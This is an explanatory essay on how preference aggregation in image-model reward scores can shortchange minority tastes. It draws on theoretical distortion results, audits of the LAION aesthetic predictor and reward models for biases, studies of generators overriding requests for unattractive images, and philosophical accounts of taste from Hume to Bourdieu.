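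Shirali and colleagues generalized this into an impossibility result. With at least two options and two types of user, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the options rank by average reward. This holds for any choice formula in which probabilities vary continuously with the gap in value. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for error-free choices. Halpern and colleagues mention one exception, a formula in which the win rate rises linearly with the gap in value.

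The anonymity of the votes is a bigger obstacle than their number. If a developer showed the two pictures to each person twice, and the noise was independent each time, about 87% of the first population would repeat their choice, compared with 50% of the second, so the two populations would be easy to tell apart. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of tastes, under some assumptions about how tastes relate to features of the options. They add that the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. Datasets without annotator identities, such as HPSv2's, can't be used to link choices made by the same person.

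### How much satisfaction can be lost

An imperfect ranking might still lead to good pictures. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion. For a given population, they take the ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction that a method delivers. In the example, always serving the polished picture gives a ratio of 0.66 / 0.40 = 1.65. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio that any population could produce, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

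Gölz and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. They compare standard preference tuning with Nash learning, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in a vote. Tuning usually includes a penalty or limit that keeps the new model close to the original, so they give bounds with and without one. For large β, the bounds are:

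| Method | No closeness limit | With a closeness limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Standard preference tuning | worst case between about β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The exact form of β/2 is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20. Without a closeness limit, standard tuning can't do worse than the square of that value, which is about 6.4 at β = 5 and 100 at β = 20.

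The lower bound for all methods comes from a population much like the one in the polished-and-grainy example. Suppose β = 20 and one of many pictures is special. About 43% of people value the special picture at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 57% value it at 0 and every other picture at 0.1. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, so no method can tell from anonymous votes which picture is special. The special picture's average value is more than seven times that of any other picture, and the ratio approaches 10 as the majority's preference gets weaker.

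The exponential loss arises differently and falls on the majority. Suppose people love picture C, which appears in most comparisons but which the original generator almost never makes. Pictures A and B nearly always lose to C. The majority likes A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority loves B. The minority's votes can make B lose to C slightly less often than A does, so B scores higher than A. The closeness limit prevents the generator from making C, so tuning pushes it towards B, which almost nobody wants. If developers' choice of one picture in a comparison depends on the other, the loss has no upper limit, even at a fixed β.

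In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the outputs being compared and those the original model produces. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative setting, its distortion is of order β × *B*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *B* is the upper limit, on a logarithmic scale, on how much more likely an output is in the comparisons than in the original model. If the comparisons use the model's own outputs, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

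Both analyses are purely theoretical, consider one prompt at a time, and were developed with language models in mind. The mathematics would apply to images too, but the favourable case probably doesn't describe many image generators. HPSv3 and the Arena reward model, for example, both learned from images made by many different generators. Images also contain so much detail that a typical image from one generator could be extremely unlikely under another. *B* might then be too large for the bound to be useful.

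*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) also tested the methods on ordinary tastes rather than worst cases, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It simulated one error-free choice per person, a setting in which the theory gives no guarantee. For each of six overlapping groups, it then divided the satisfaction that the best single mix of coffees for that group could have given by the satisfaction the group received. With Nash learning, this ratio averaged 1.28 for the worst-served group, so that group got about 78% of what it could have had. Serving the coffees at random gave a better ratio, 1.12. Learning from everyone's votes raised satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups.

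In a second study, a language model played different characters and rated six answers to a factual question. Nash learning did better than random serving, scoring 1.36 against 1.74 (lower is better). Two of the six answers were false, and few of the characters preferred them. This result fits the distinction between soundness and taste. Pooling votes is a good way to remove pictures that nearly everyone dislikes, but when the remaining options are all acceptable, pooling can leave some groups worse off than random serving would.

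### Why annotators might misreport

If a score follows the Borda count, some annotators can get a result they prefer by voting against their own taste. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. If we count each person's preference between each pair, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. If those three ranked green above red, blue would come first with 6 wins, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4.

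Suppose two of the blue supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red. Red falls to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue comes first with the same 6 as before. The two get their favourite by lying about a comparison that didn't involve it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this well-known weakness of the Borda count carries over to any reward model trained in the standard way.

The example also shows that the Borda count can differ from majority rule, since blue would beat both other colours in a head-to-head vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that limits this conflict, which is that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if each pair is labelled by only one evaluator. Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic and in HPSv2's training data have just one label. But an image scorer generalises from thousands of similar pairs, so it may behave more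 as if many people had voted on each pair.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One rule takes a separate vote on each decision the system will face and counts only which side each person is on. Another picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. The proofs assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features. The first rule works because it ignores how strongly people say they feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But a developer would need that information to serve the 40% who care a great deal about the grainy picture.

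For images, the risk probably depends on who is voting. A hired annotator has little reason to care which style a future generator tends to produce, and a single vote among hundreds of thousands changes almost nothing. Users of a public voting site who wanted more of one style would have a motive, and a large enough group of them would have some influence.

### Does averaging make pictures bland?

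*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like training helps explain why some models feel like "the safe average". Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. Whether the result is a compromise depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as a picture differs more from their ideal.

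In a simple example, pictures lie on a line from 0 (fully polished) to 1 (fully grainy), and the ideal picture is at 0 for 60% of users and at 1 for the other 40%. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from a user's ideal, the average for a picture at *x* is 0.6*x*² + 0.4(1 − *x*)². The best single picture by this measure is at *x* = 0.4, a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Its average dissatisfaction is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the majority's ideal.

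Suppose instead that people are satisfied only with pictures within 0.2 of their ideal. A picture at 0.4 then satisfies nobody, while any picture between 0 and 0.2 satisfies the whole majority and none of the minority. The best single picture is therefore at the majority's end of the line. It isn't a bland compromise, and to the majority the generator seems to have excellent taste.

A score fitted to votes may not rank the compromise highest, even when the compromise is best. If comparison pictures are spread evenly along the line and people choose without error, the picture at *x* has a Borda count of 0.6(1 − *x*) + 0.4*x*, or 0.6 − 0.2*x*. This is highest at 0, the majority's ideal, even if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. With noisy choices at β = 5, the peak moves to about 0.4, because how consistently people choose again reflects how much they care.

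Bland results are more likely when some people prefer the middle option. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries get the highest score because they win just over half of their comparisons with each alternative.

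Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey answers from 5,101 Americans about whether their next car might be electric. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people affiliated with neither party valued each answer. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

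Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example from chatbots, using data in which half the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, and a model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time, a compromise that suits neither aim.

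Tuning then determines how much a narrow lead in score affects the generator's output. If the closeness penalty has weight λ, the ideal tuned generator makes each picture with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* sets up the same trade-off for image generators. In the polished-and-grainy example at β = 20, the 53% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.11. If the original generator makes the two pictures equally often, the tuned one makes the polished picture 53% of the time with λ = 1, 76% with λ = 0.1, and 99.7% with λ = 0.02. At λ = 0.02, the 40% of users who strongly prefer grain would almost never see it unless they asked.

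## Whose taste do image models favour?

The polished and grainy pictures were hypothetical, but two studies from 2026 examined real scores and real generators. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION aesthetic predictor, which helped to choose the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They found that it gives its highest scores to recognisable views and portraits. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked generators for deliberately unattractive pictures and found that some returned polished ones instead.

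### Which pictures pass the filter

LAION ran the predictor over its collection of 5.86 billion captioned web images and published subsets based on the scores. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5 out of 10, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Researchers often fine-tune generators on the smaller subset, and some treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality picture. Taylor and colleagues therefore compared images that scored above and below 6.5.

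They also scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, or about one in 1,400.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
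| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor rates art by white, Western tastes. The table supports this only in part. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western canon, has the lowest median score, and European sculpture and decorative arts score about the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Scores differ more between pictures and objects. The 177 images that passed include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs.

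According to the audit, a preference for flat, figurative work may explain some of the gap. The audit also uses the museum's categories, which put the art of three continents and many centuries into one department, a relic of the colonial idea of "primitive art". A comparison limited to paintings from different cultures would be a fairer test of cultural bias. Whatever the cause of the gap, a filter set at 6.5 would remove every Egyptian and Islamic work in the collection.

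The second art collection, WikiArt, allows a closer like-for-like comparison. Its 81,444 works are mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. About 12% of the cityscapes reached 6.5, along with 5% of the portraits and 4% of the landscapes, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Of the pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 of 214 passed, as did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures passed, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479. Cortès and Blanchard could account for as much as 70% of the cityscapes that passed, so they may explain most of that genre's lead, but the gap between representational and abstract work doesn't depend on them.

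Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That description fits some of the results poorly. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177 museum images that passed, and their landscapes use drawn outlines and flat colour. Dalí, on the other hand, often painted impossible scenes in almost photographic detail. A preference for familiar, recognisable scenes would fit both collections better.

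### How the predictor was made

Taylor and colleagues also reconstructed the predictor's history from its code, its data and an unlisted video they found through an old chat message. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor on his own. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the predictor, a small network, turns those numbers into a rating. Schuhmann tried other designs but found this one "worked best just from visual inspection".

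He trained it on three sets of ratings:

- AVA, the collection of photography-contest entries, supplied 255,530 images, or about 60% of the total.
- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions supplied 146,372 AI-generated pictures, or about 34%. They came from 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. With an average of 1.2 ratings per picture, this set has about 176,000 ratings, which matches the total often quoted for the whole predictor.
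- LAION-Logos supplied 26,730 images from the web, or about 6%, to teach the predictor about pictures that contain text. Eighteen volunteers rated them.

Schuhmann included each set once, rather than repeating one to give it more influence, and again gave his "subjective taste" as the reason. At least half of the pictures in the two newer sets have only one rating, so a picture's target score is often one person's opinion.

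The sets also measure different things. Volunteers for the newer sets rated how much they liked a picture, while AVA's voters judged how well a photograph met the theme of a contest. AVA's creators found that contests with themes such as fear drew lower ratings overall, so a model trained on the averages could learn to score frightening pictures lower. According to the Simulacra set's documentation, its raters were mostly Western and their taste would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

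This history makes the audit's results plausible, but it doesn't establish which training set caused them. Someone could find out by retraining the predictor without each set in turn and rescoring the museum's images. Schuhmann recognised the model's limits and asked for volunteers to improve it, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026. Few developers now disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the predictor has influenced current generators.

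### Does the predictor also favour anime?

Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open image generator, reports almost the opposite fault. It says the LAION predictor gives disproportionately high scores to anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated pictures. Baidu had art-trained annotators rank 1,000 images and compared the rankings with the scores of four predictors. The correlation was 0.29 for LAION's predictor, 0.43 and 0.45 for two newer ones, and 0.74 for Baidu's own, where 1 would mean the predictor put the images in the same order as the annotators.

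Both reports could be right, because they compare different things. The WikiArt results compare Cortès with Picasso and don't show how either would fare against anime, which usually depicts recognisable people and places. But a preference for anime is hard to reconcile with a measure of photorealism. It also fits poorly with the scores for WikiArt's illustrations, since only 11 of 1,902 reached 6.5.

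The evidence about anime is thin, because Baidu shows only a few chosen examples and points to one anime picture and two snapshots as overrated. The correlation of 0.29 comes from a proper test, but it shows only that the predictor disagrees with the annotators, not which kinds of picture it overrates. Baidu's explanation is that the training data came from AI communities, but Taylor and colleagues count about a third of the images as coming from them. That third might be enough to raise the scores of anime and AI-generated pictures, while the photographs raise the scores of realistic scenes.

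A predictor's scores can be too generous only relative to someone's taste. Baidu recruited people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography and required them to pass an aesthetic test. An anime fan might agree more with LAION's scores. Baidu trained its own predictor on judgements gathered in a similar way, so the 0.74 partly reflects how well the model learned one kind of annotator's taste.

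Baidu also found that rankings became inconsistent when several annotators worked on the same pool of images, because their standards interfered with one another. Stable private taste would produce this problem. Baidu instead had each annotator rank a separate set alone, then combined the labels. The resulting predictor helped to select the generator's training data. Baidu sorted its images into 10,000 categories and trained the generator more on categories with higher aesthetic scores, favouring the higher-scoring images within each. If the annotators dislike a whole genre, the training data will include less of it.

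### Faces and the people in them

Taylor and colleagues also compared the captions of LAION images above and below 6.5, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(caption has the word and image passes) / (P(caption has the word) × P(image passes))].

A value of zero means that images whose captions contain the word pass as often as any others. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms, with 15,706 images passing. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims passed less often than expected, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often.

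These correlations are with words in web captions, which often leave out who is in a picture. People seldom write "European" under a photograph of a European. Some counts are also small. "Gay" appeared with 102 images that passed, "lesbian" with 20 and "non-binary" with none. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) had the same PMI, −0.95, but the figure for "white" comes from 9,617 images that passed and the figure for "Latino" from 26. Many of those 9,617 captions may describe a white dress or a white wall rather than a person.

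Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a "male gaze", following the critic John Berger, who argued that Western art presents women for the pleasure of a male viewer. Their own WikiArt figures complicate this interpretation, because Berger wrote largely about the nude, yet only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher, compared with about 3% of WikiArt as a whole.

Editing faces avoids the problem with captions. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) altered 40 traits, one at a time, in 100 celebrity portraits. They found no clear pattern in the LAION predictor's scores, which correlated most strongly with blond hair (0.37), followed by pointed noses and earrings. Some of these traits are more common in pictures of women, so the test doesn't rule out a bias towards such pictures, but it gives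 little support to the male-gaze reading.

The result was much clearer for the reward models. Scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49) correlated most strongly with whether a face had been edited to look more attractive. The correlation was weaker for ImageReward (0.30), possibly because its annotators were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and fit to the prompt.

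Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the others, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Annotators trying to judge an image's technical quality may therefore also be reporting their taste in faces. People agree about faces more than about most other subjects, so this taste is widely shared, but it poorly serves users who want an ordinary-looking face.

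Audits of how models score faces can easily mislead. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in images and rescored them. On AI-generated faces, the LAION predictor seemed to favour darker skin strongly. On 210 real photographs, that preference vanished, and a change in either direction lowered the score. The predictor was apparently reacting to the editing, not the skin tone. Xu changed only lightness, so the result is little evidence about race, which people also judge from hair and face shape.

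*Bias at the End of the Score* tested race more directly, using sets of pictures that differ only in the race or gender of the person shown. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that two reward models, HPS (from the same series as HPSv2) and ImageReward, generally ranked White people highest. They also adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the finished picture's score. After they did this with either model, a classifier labelled as White more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people, even though the prompts hadn't mentioned race. Raising PickScore's score instead increased the rate of sexualised content by 19% for women and 7% for men. Preference tuning changes the generator itself rather than the starting noise, but it also pushes the generator's output towards pictures that score highly.

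### Asking for an unattractive picture

Most of these findings concern pictures for which the user didn't specify the trait in question. Guo and colleagues studied pictures for which the user does. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and chose two to four qualities for each, such as lighting, colour or detail, from a list of 12. For each quality, they looked up how an existing rating guide describes a bad result and had a language model write a prompt for that result. One prompt was for a blurry, noisy, distorted cat, and another was for an extremely blurred food counter.

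Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the unattractive prompt. A language model then judged which of the two fitted the unattractive prompt better. The generator succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from that prompt, even by a small margin.

| Generator | Further training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | starting point for the next two | 56% |
| DanceFlux | tuned on preference scores | 36% |
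| PrefFlux | tuned on pairwise preferences | 60% |
| Flux Krea | tuned from a rawer version of Flux Dev | 78% |
| SDXL | starting model | 72% |
| Playground | preference-tuned relative of SDXL | 58% |
| SD3.5 Medium | starting model | 71% |
| SD3.5 Medium | tuned on PickScore | 69% |
| SD3.5 Medium | tuned to follow instructions | 72% |
| Nano Banana | Google's commercial generator | 99% |

In about 64% of cases, the picture DanceFlux made from the explicit request matched that request no better than the one it made from the plain caption. Flux Dev failed in this way only 44% of the time, so tuning probably caused some of DanceFlux's failures. But tuning on preferences doesn't always have this effect. The difference between SD3.5 Medium and its PickScore version is well within chance, and Flux Krea did best in its family although its makers had tuned it too. Guo and colleagues suggest that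 the makers tuned it lightly, or towards a less general taste.

The language model is a reasonable judge. Its kappa with human judges was 0.80, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with it on 85% of the pairs.

Guo and colleagues then gave reward models the unattractive prompt and both pictures, and counted how often each model scored the judge's choice higher. For comparison, they also tested CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which match pictures to text and have had no preference training.

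| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L | 0.913 |
| PickScore | 0.851 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 |
| MPS | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 |

The comparison suggests that the prompts were understandable and that preference training caused the reward models' errors. But a high accuracy on this test doesn't prove that a model understood the prompt. CLIP-L's accuracy and its F1 score, another measure of success that the paper reports, are compatible only if the unattractive picture was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more. A program that always chose the uglier picture would therefore score about 0.90 without reading the prompt, and would beat every reward model in the table. (BLIP-L's two figures don't fit the same set of pairs, so one of them may be a misprint.) HPSv3's low score is still informative, because it means that the model chose the more conventional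 picture in about 60% of the pairs, against the prompt.

A test with faces gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time, against 96% for BLIP. HPSv3's accuracy was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. In one example on a conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), the happy face scored 14.6 and the angry one 11.4. The older HPSv2 was much more faithful to the prompt, with 70% accuracy for anger and 88% for sadness.

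### Low scores for real photographs and paintings

The unattractive prompts came from descriptions of bad images, and some read like lists of faults. A critic could say that reward models are right to penalise blur and that few artists would ask for objects that warp chaotically. Guo and colleagues answer that, of their qualities, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose.

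Researchers collected 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs from professional platforms. A generator made a clean version of each from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the style, and gave the clean version 5.9 points more on average, with most scores falling between 0 and 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitate worn or damaged film. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 would predict that the clean picture wins more than 99% of the time. Part of the gap may come from comparing photographs with generated pictures, since it was much smaller when both were AI-generated. HPSv3 had also probably been trained on few photographs like these, because its makers used an aesthetic predictor to pick its training photographs.

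Paintings also scored low. About 10,000 works from LAPIS averaged 5.86, which would rank them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. Pictures that Nano Banana made from plain captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3.

HPSv3 wasn't built to judge paintings, so these scores fall outside its training domain. Guo and colleagues reply that a text-matching model easily matched the paintings to their captions, and that low scores will steer generators away from such styles whatever the reason for them. The first point shows that the subjects were recognisable, but not that the score is meaningful for a painting. The second would hold if a generator's imitation of Munch scored as low as a photograph of the original. That seems likely, but scoring the originals can't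 confirm it.

HPSv3's annotators were also a fairly narrow group. Guo and colleagues report that about 89% were between 18 and 40. Age alone probably explains little of the differences in taste, since people of the same age disagree so much, but older users had little influence on the score.

### When a default becomes an override

A natural reply is that most people like clear, cheerful, well-lit pictures, and a product has to produce something when the prompt is vague. On this view, pleasing the majority is a sensible choice, and anyone who wants something else can ask for it.

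Guo and colleagues accept part of this. They say a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, provided it follows a user's request for something different. They object to sacrificing the minority's experience to please the majority, and add that users who keep getting polished pictures learn to think their own taste is wrong. They call this "reversed alignment", because the users end up adapting to the model. They argue for this effect but don't measure it. Their most practical answer is that one model can serve both groups, since Nano Banana makes conventional pictures well and also complied with 99% of the requests for unattractive ones.

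When a model's default leans one way, users can ask for something else. A user who gets a glossy cottage can add "muted woodcut" to the prompt, if they know to use those words. This doesn't help with DanceFlux, because its users had already asked for what they wanted. Mannering and colleagues likewise found that preference-tuned generation can override a prompt for an unattractive face, and the tuned FLUX.2-dev overrode a requested style when it turned a storybook picture into a photograph.

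The two problems need different tests. Researchers can find a model's default style with prompts that name no style, then check whether users can change it by asking for a specific one. The museum audit did neither, since it scored existing pictures and generated none. But filtering the training data can turn a default preference into one that users can't override. A generator trained on hardly any Cubist paintings may be unable to make a convincing one, however clearly the user asks.

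Guo and colleagues tried to find out whether DanceFlux was unable to make unattractive images or simply favoured attractive ones. They gave it pictures that Nano Banana had already made from prompts for unattractive images, along with those prompts, and asked for new versions. DanceFlux cleaned the pictures up, raising their HPSv3 score by 3.1 points. Flux Krea, given the same pictures and prompts, raised the score by 2.2 points and kept some of the unattractive features.

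## Is there a correct standard of taste?

One defence of a single score is that some pictures really are better than others, so anyone who keeps preferring the worse ones has worse taste. If that were true, a developer could treat many minority tastes as mistakes. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether taste can be mistaken, mostly with poems and paintings in mind.

### Why some tastes seem better than others

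David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepted that beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects, which seems to make all feelings about a poem equally right. But he noticed that people abandon this view when two works are far apart in quality. He thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with John Milton was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

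His explanation is that human nature makes certain qualities pleasing. Someone who isn't pleased may have a fault in their faculties, much as a person with a fever can't judge flavours. The standard of taste is therefore the joint verdict of people whose judgement is in good order. Hume thinks such people are rare, because they need five traits:

- delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities even when they are mixed with others
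- practice, which includes returning to the same work several times
- comparison of many kinds and degrees of excellence
- freedom from prejudice, which includes taking the viewpoint of the audience the artist had in mind
- good sense, to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

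Hume's other evidence is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but foreigners and later generations see the faults.

Hume says that even good judges will differ, through no fault of their own, because of their temperaments and the customs of their age and country. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people like simplicity while others like ornament. Hume calls these differences of temperament "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can settle them. Customs make familiar ways of life easier to enjoy, but Hume is stricter about them and won't excuse a poem that depicts cruelty without condemning it.

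A preference for grainy images over glossy ones looks like a difference of temperament, so Hume's standard would allow it. But he gives no clear test for telling temperament apart from a lack of delicacy, so a developer who wanted to dismiss the preference could always call it a lack of delicacy.

### Is the standard circular?

Critics have charged Hume with arguing in a circle, because on his account good art is what true judges approve of, but people seem to recognise true judges by their approval of good art. Some of his remarks make the charge plausible. He says the best way to detect delicate taste is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed on, and that only someone used to "superior beauties" would find a vulgar ballad harsh. He also raises the question of how to tell true judges from pretenders, and admits that it is embarrassing.

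He answers that these are questions of fact. People can investigate whether someone notices small differences, reasons well or holds a grudge against the artist without first agreeing on which works are good. A key, not a third taster's opinion, proved the wine tasters right. Practice and comparison are harder to assess without circularity, since a lifetime spent with bad paintings might produce a bad judge. But one could ask for experience of many kinds of work without first ranking the kinds.

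Another reply starts from the test of time. Survival is a historical fact, so one could find works that have lasted, look for people who respond strongly to them, and trust those people about new work. Hume may not have meant this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that his old-fashioned terms invite conflicting readings. Survival is also imperfect evidence of quality, because it depends partly on who had the power to print, teach and preserve works. Hume was confident that it was absurd to rank John Bunyan level with Joseph Addison, yet far more people now read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than Addison's essays.

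### Demanding agreement without proof

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) begins from a different puzzle. Someone who calls a picture beautiful, rather than just saying they like it, expects others to agree but can't prove to them that it is beautiful. Nehamas's *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment* shows why a proof is hard to give. Close observation of social life gives Proust's great novel its power but makes the Goncourt brothers' diaries boring, so it can't be a general reason for admiring a book. According to Kant, people who judge something beautiful still speak with a "universal voice", without waiting to find out whether others agree.

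Kant's justification has two main premises. The first is that pleasure in beauty doesn't depend on wanting anything from the object, so people can't attribute it to their private needs. The second is that this pleasure comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, both of which everyone needs in order to know anything. Kant concludes that what produces this pleasure in one person ought to produce it in everyone.

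This conclusion goes further than the premises allow, because two people may have the same mental capacities but need different pictures to engage them. The experiments in which private taste outweighed shared taste for abstract paintings don't refute Kant, since he was describing what people ought to feel, not predicting what they do feel. But they make it harder to assume that people with similar minds will have similar tastes.

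### Can both sides be right?

Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, Felicity believes that he isn't, and both know the work well. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls such a disagreement faultless if neither person has made a mistake. He thinks most people find this possible in matters of taste, but a short argument seems to rule it out. Either Matisse is better or he isn't, so one of them believes something untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake.

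A realist accepts this argument and says that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this makes it puzzling how someone who looked carefully and reasoned well could have gone wrong. Another response is that each woman is only reporting her own preference, so they don't really disagree. But someone who changes their mind about Matisse may say "I was wrong to think he was better" without saying "I was wrong to think I preferred him", so believing he is better can't be the same as believing that one prefers him.

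Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. "Matisse is better" can be true from Olivia's perspective and untrue from Felicity's, and a person makes a mistake only by believing something untrue from their own perspective. Someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like, for example, can still be wrong about whether she was prettier than another. On this view, a preference label is incomplete if it doesn't record who chose.

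Kölbel's hardest task is to explain what Olivia and Felicity disagree about if each is right from her own perspective. Others deny that faultless disagreement requires relative truth. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism, and *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* also rejects the inference to relativism.

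Hume's essay suggests one alternative. If two good judges disagree only because of temperament, perhaps there is no fact about which painter is better, and "Matisse is better" is neither true nor false. Kölbel's rule would then count both women as mistaken, since each believes something that isn't true. The alternative needs a weaker rule, under which only false beliefs are mistakes.

### Whose taste passes for good taste?

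The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that what a society calls good taste is largely a marker of class. In *Distinction* (1979), he argued that people acquire it through a bourgeois upbringing and long schooling, and that displaying it sets them apart from others. His evidence included a survey of 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town, carried out in 1963 and 1967–68.

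One question was which subjects could make a beautiful photograph. People with more schooling were more willing to choose unlikely subjects such as cabbages. Those with the least schooling were the most likely to choose a sunset. Sunsets were less popular among people with a middling level of education, but more popular again among the most educated, who tended to think anything could make a beautiful photograph.

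If Bourdieu is right, Hume's five traits partly describe an expensive education, since practice and comparison take free time and access to art. Annotators chosen for their background in art might then bring the preferences of their class along with a trained eye. But the origin of a taste doesn't determine whether it is good. Some people can do calculus because of their schooling, and their answers are still correct. Bourdieu's survey also compared groups in France about sixty years ago, whereas much of the variation in taste is between individuals within a group.

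### Would agreement be worth having?

Nehamas thinks universal agreement about taste would be a loss. On his account, finding something beautiful is a guess that the work has more to offer and that spending more time with it would make life better, not a verdict reached after examining it. In his 2001 lectures, *A Promise of Happiness*, he compares it to meeting someone attractive and wanting to know them better, without yet knowing how they might change you.

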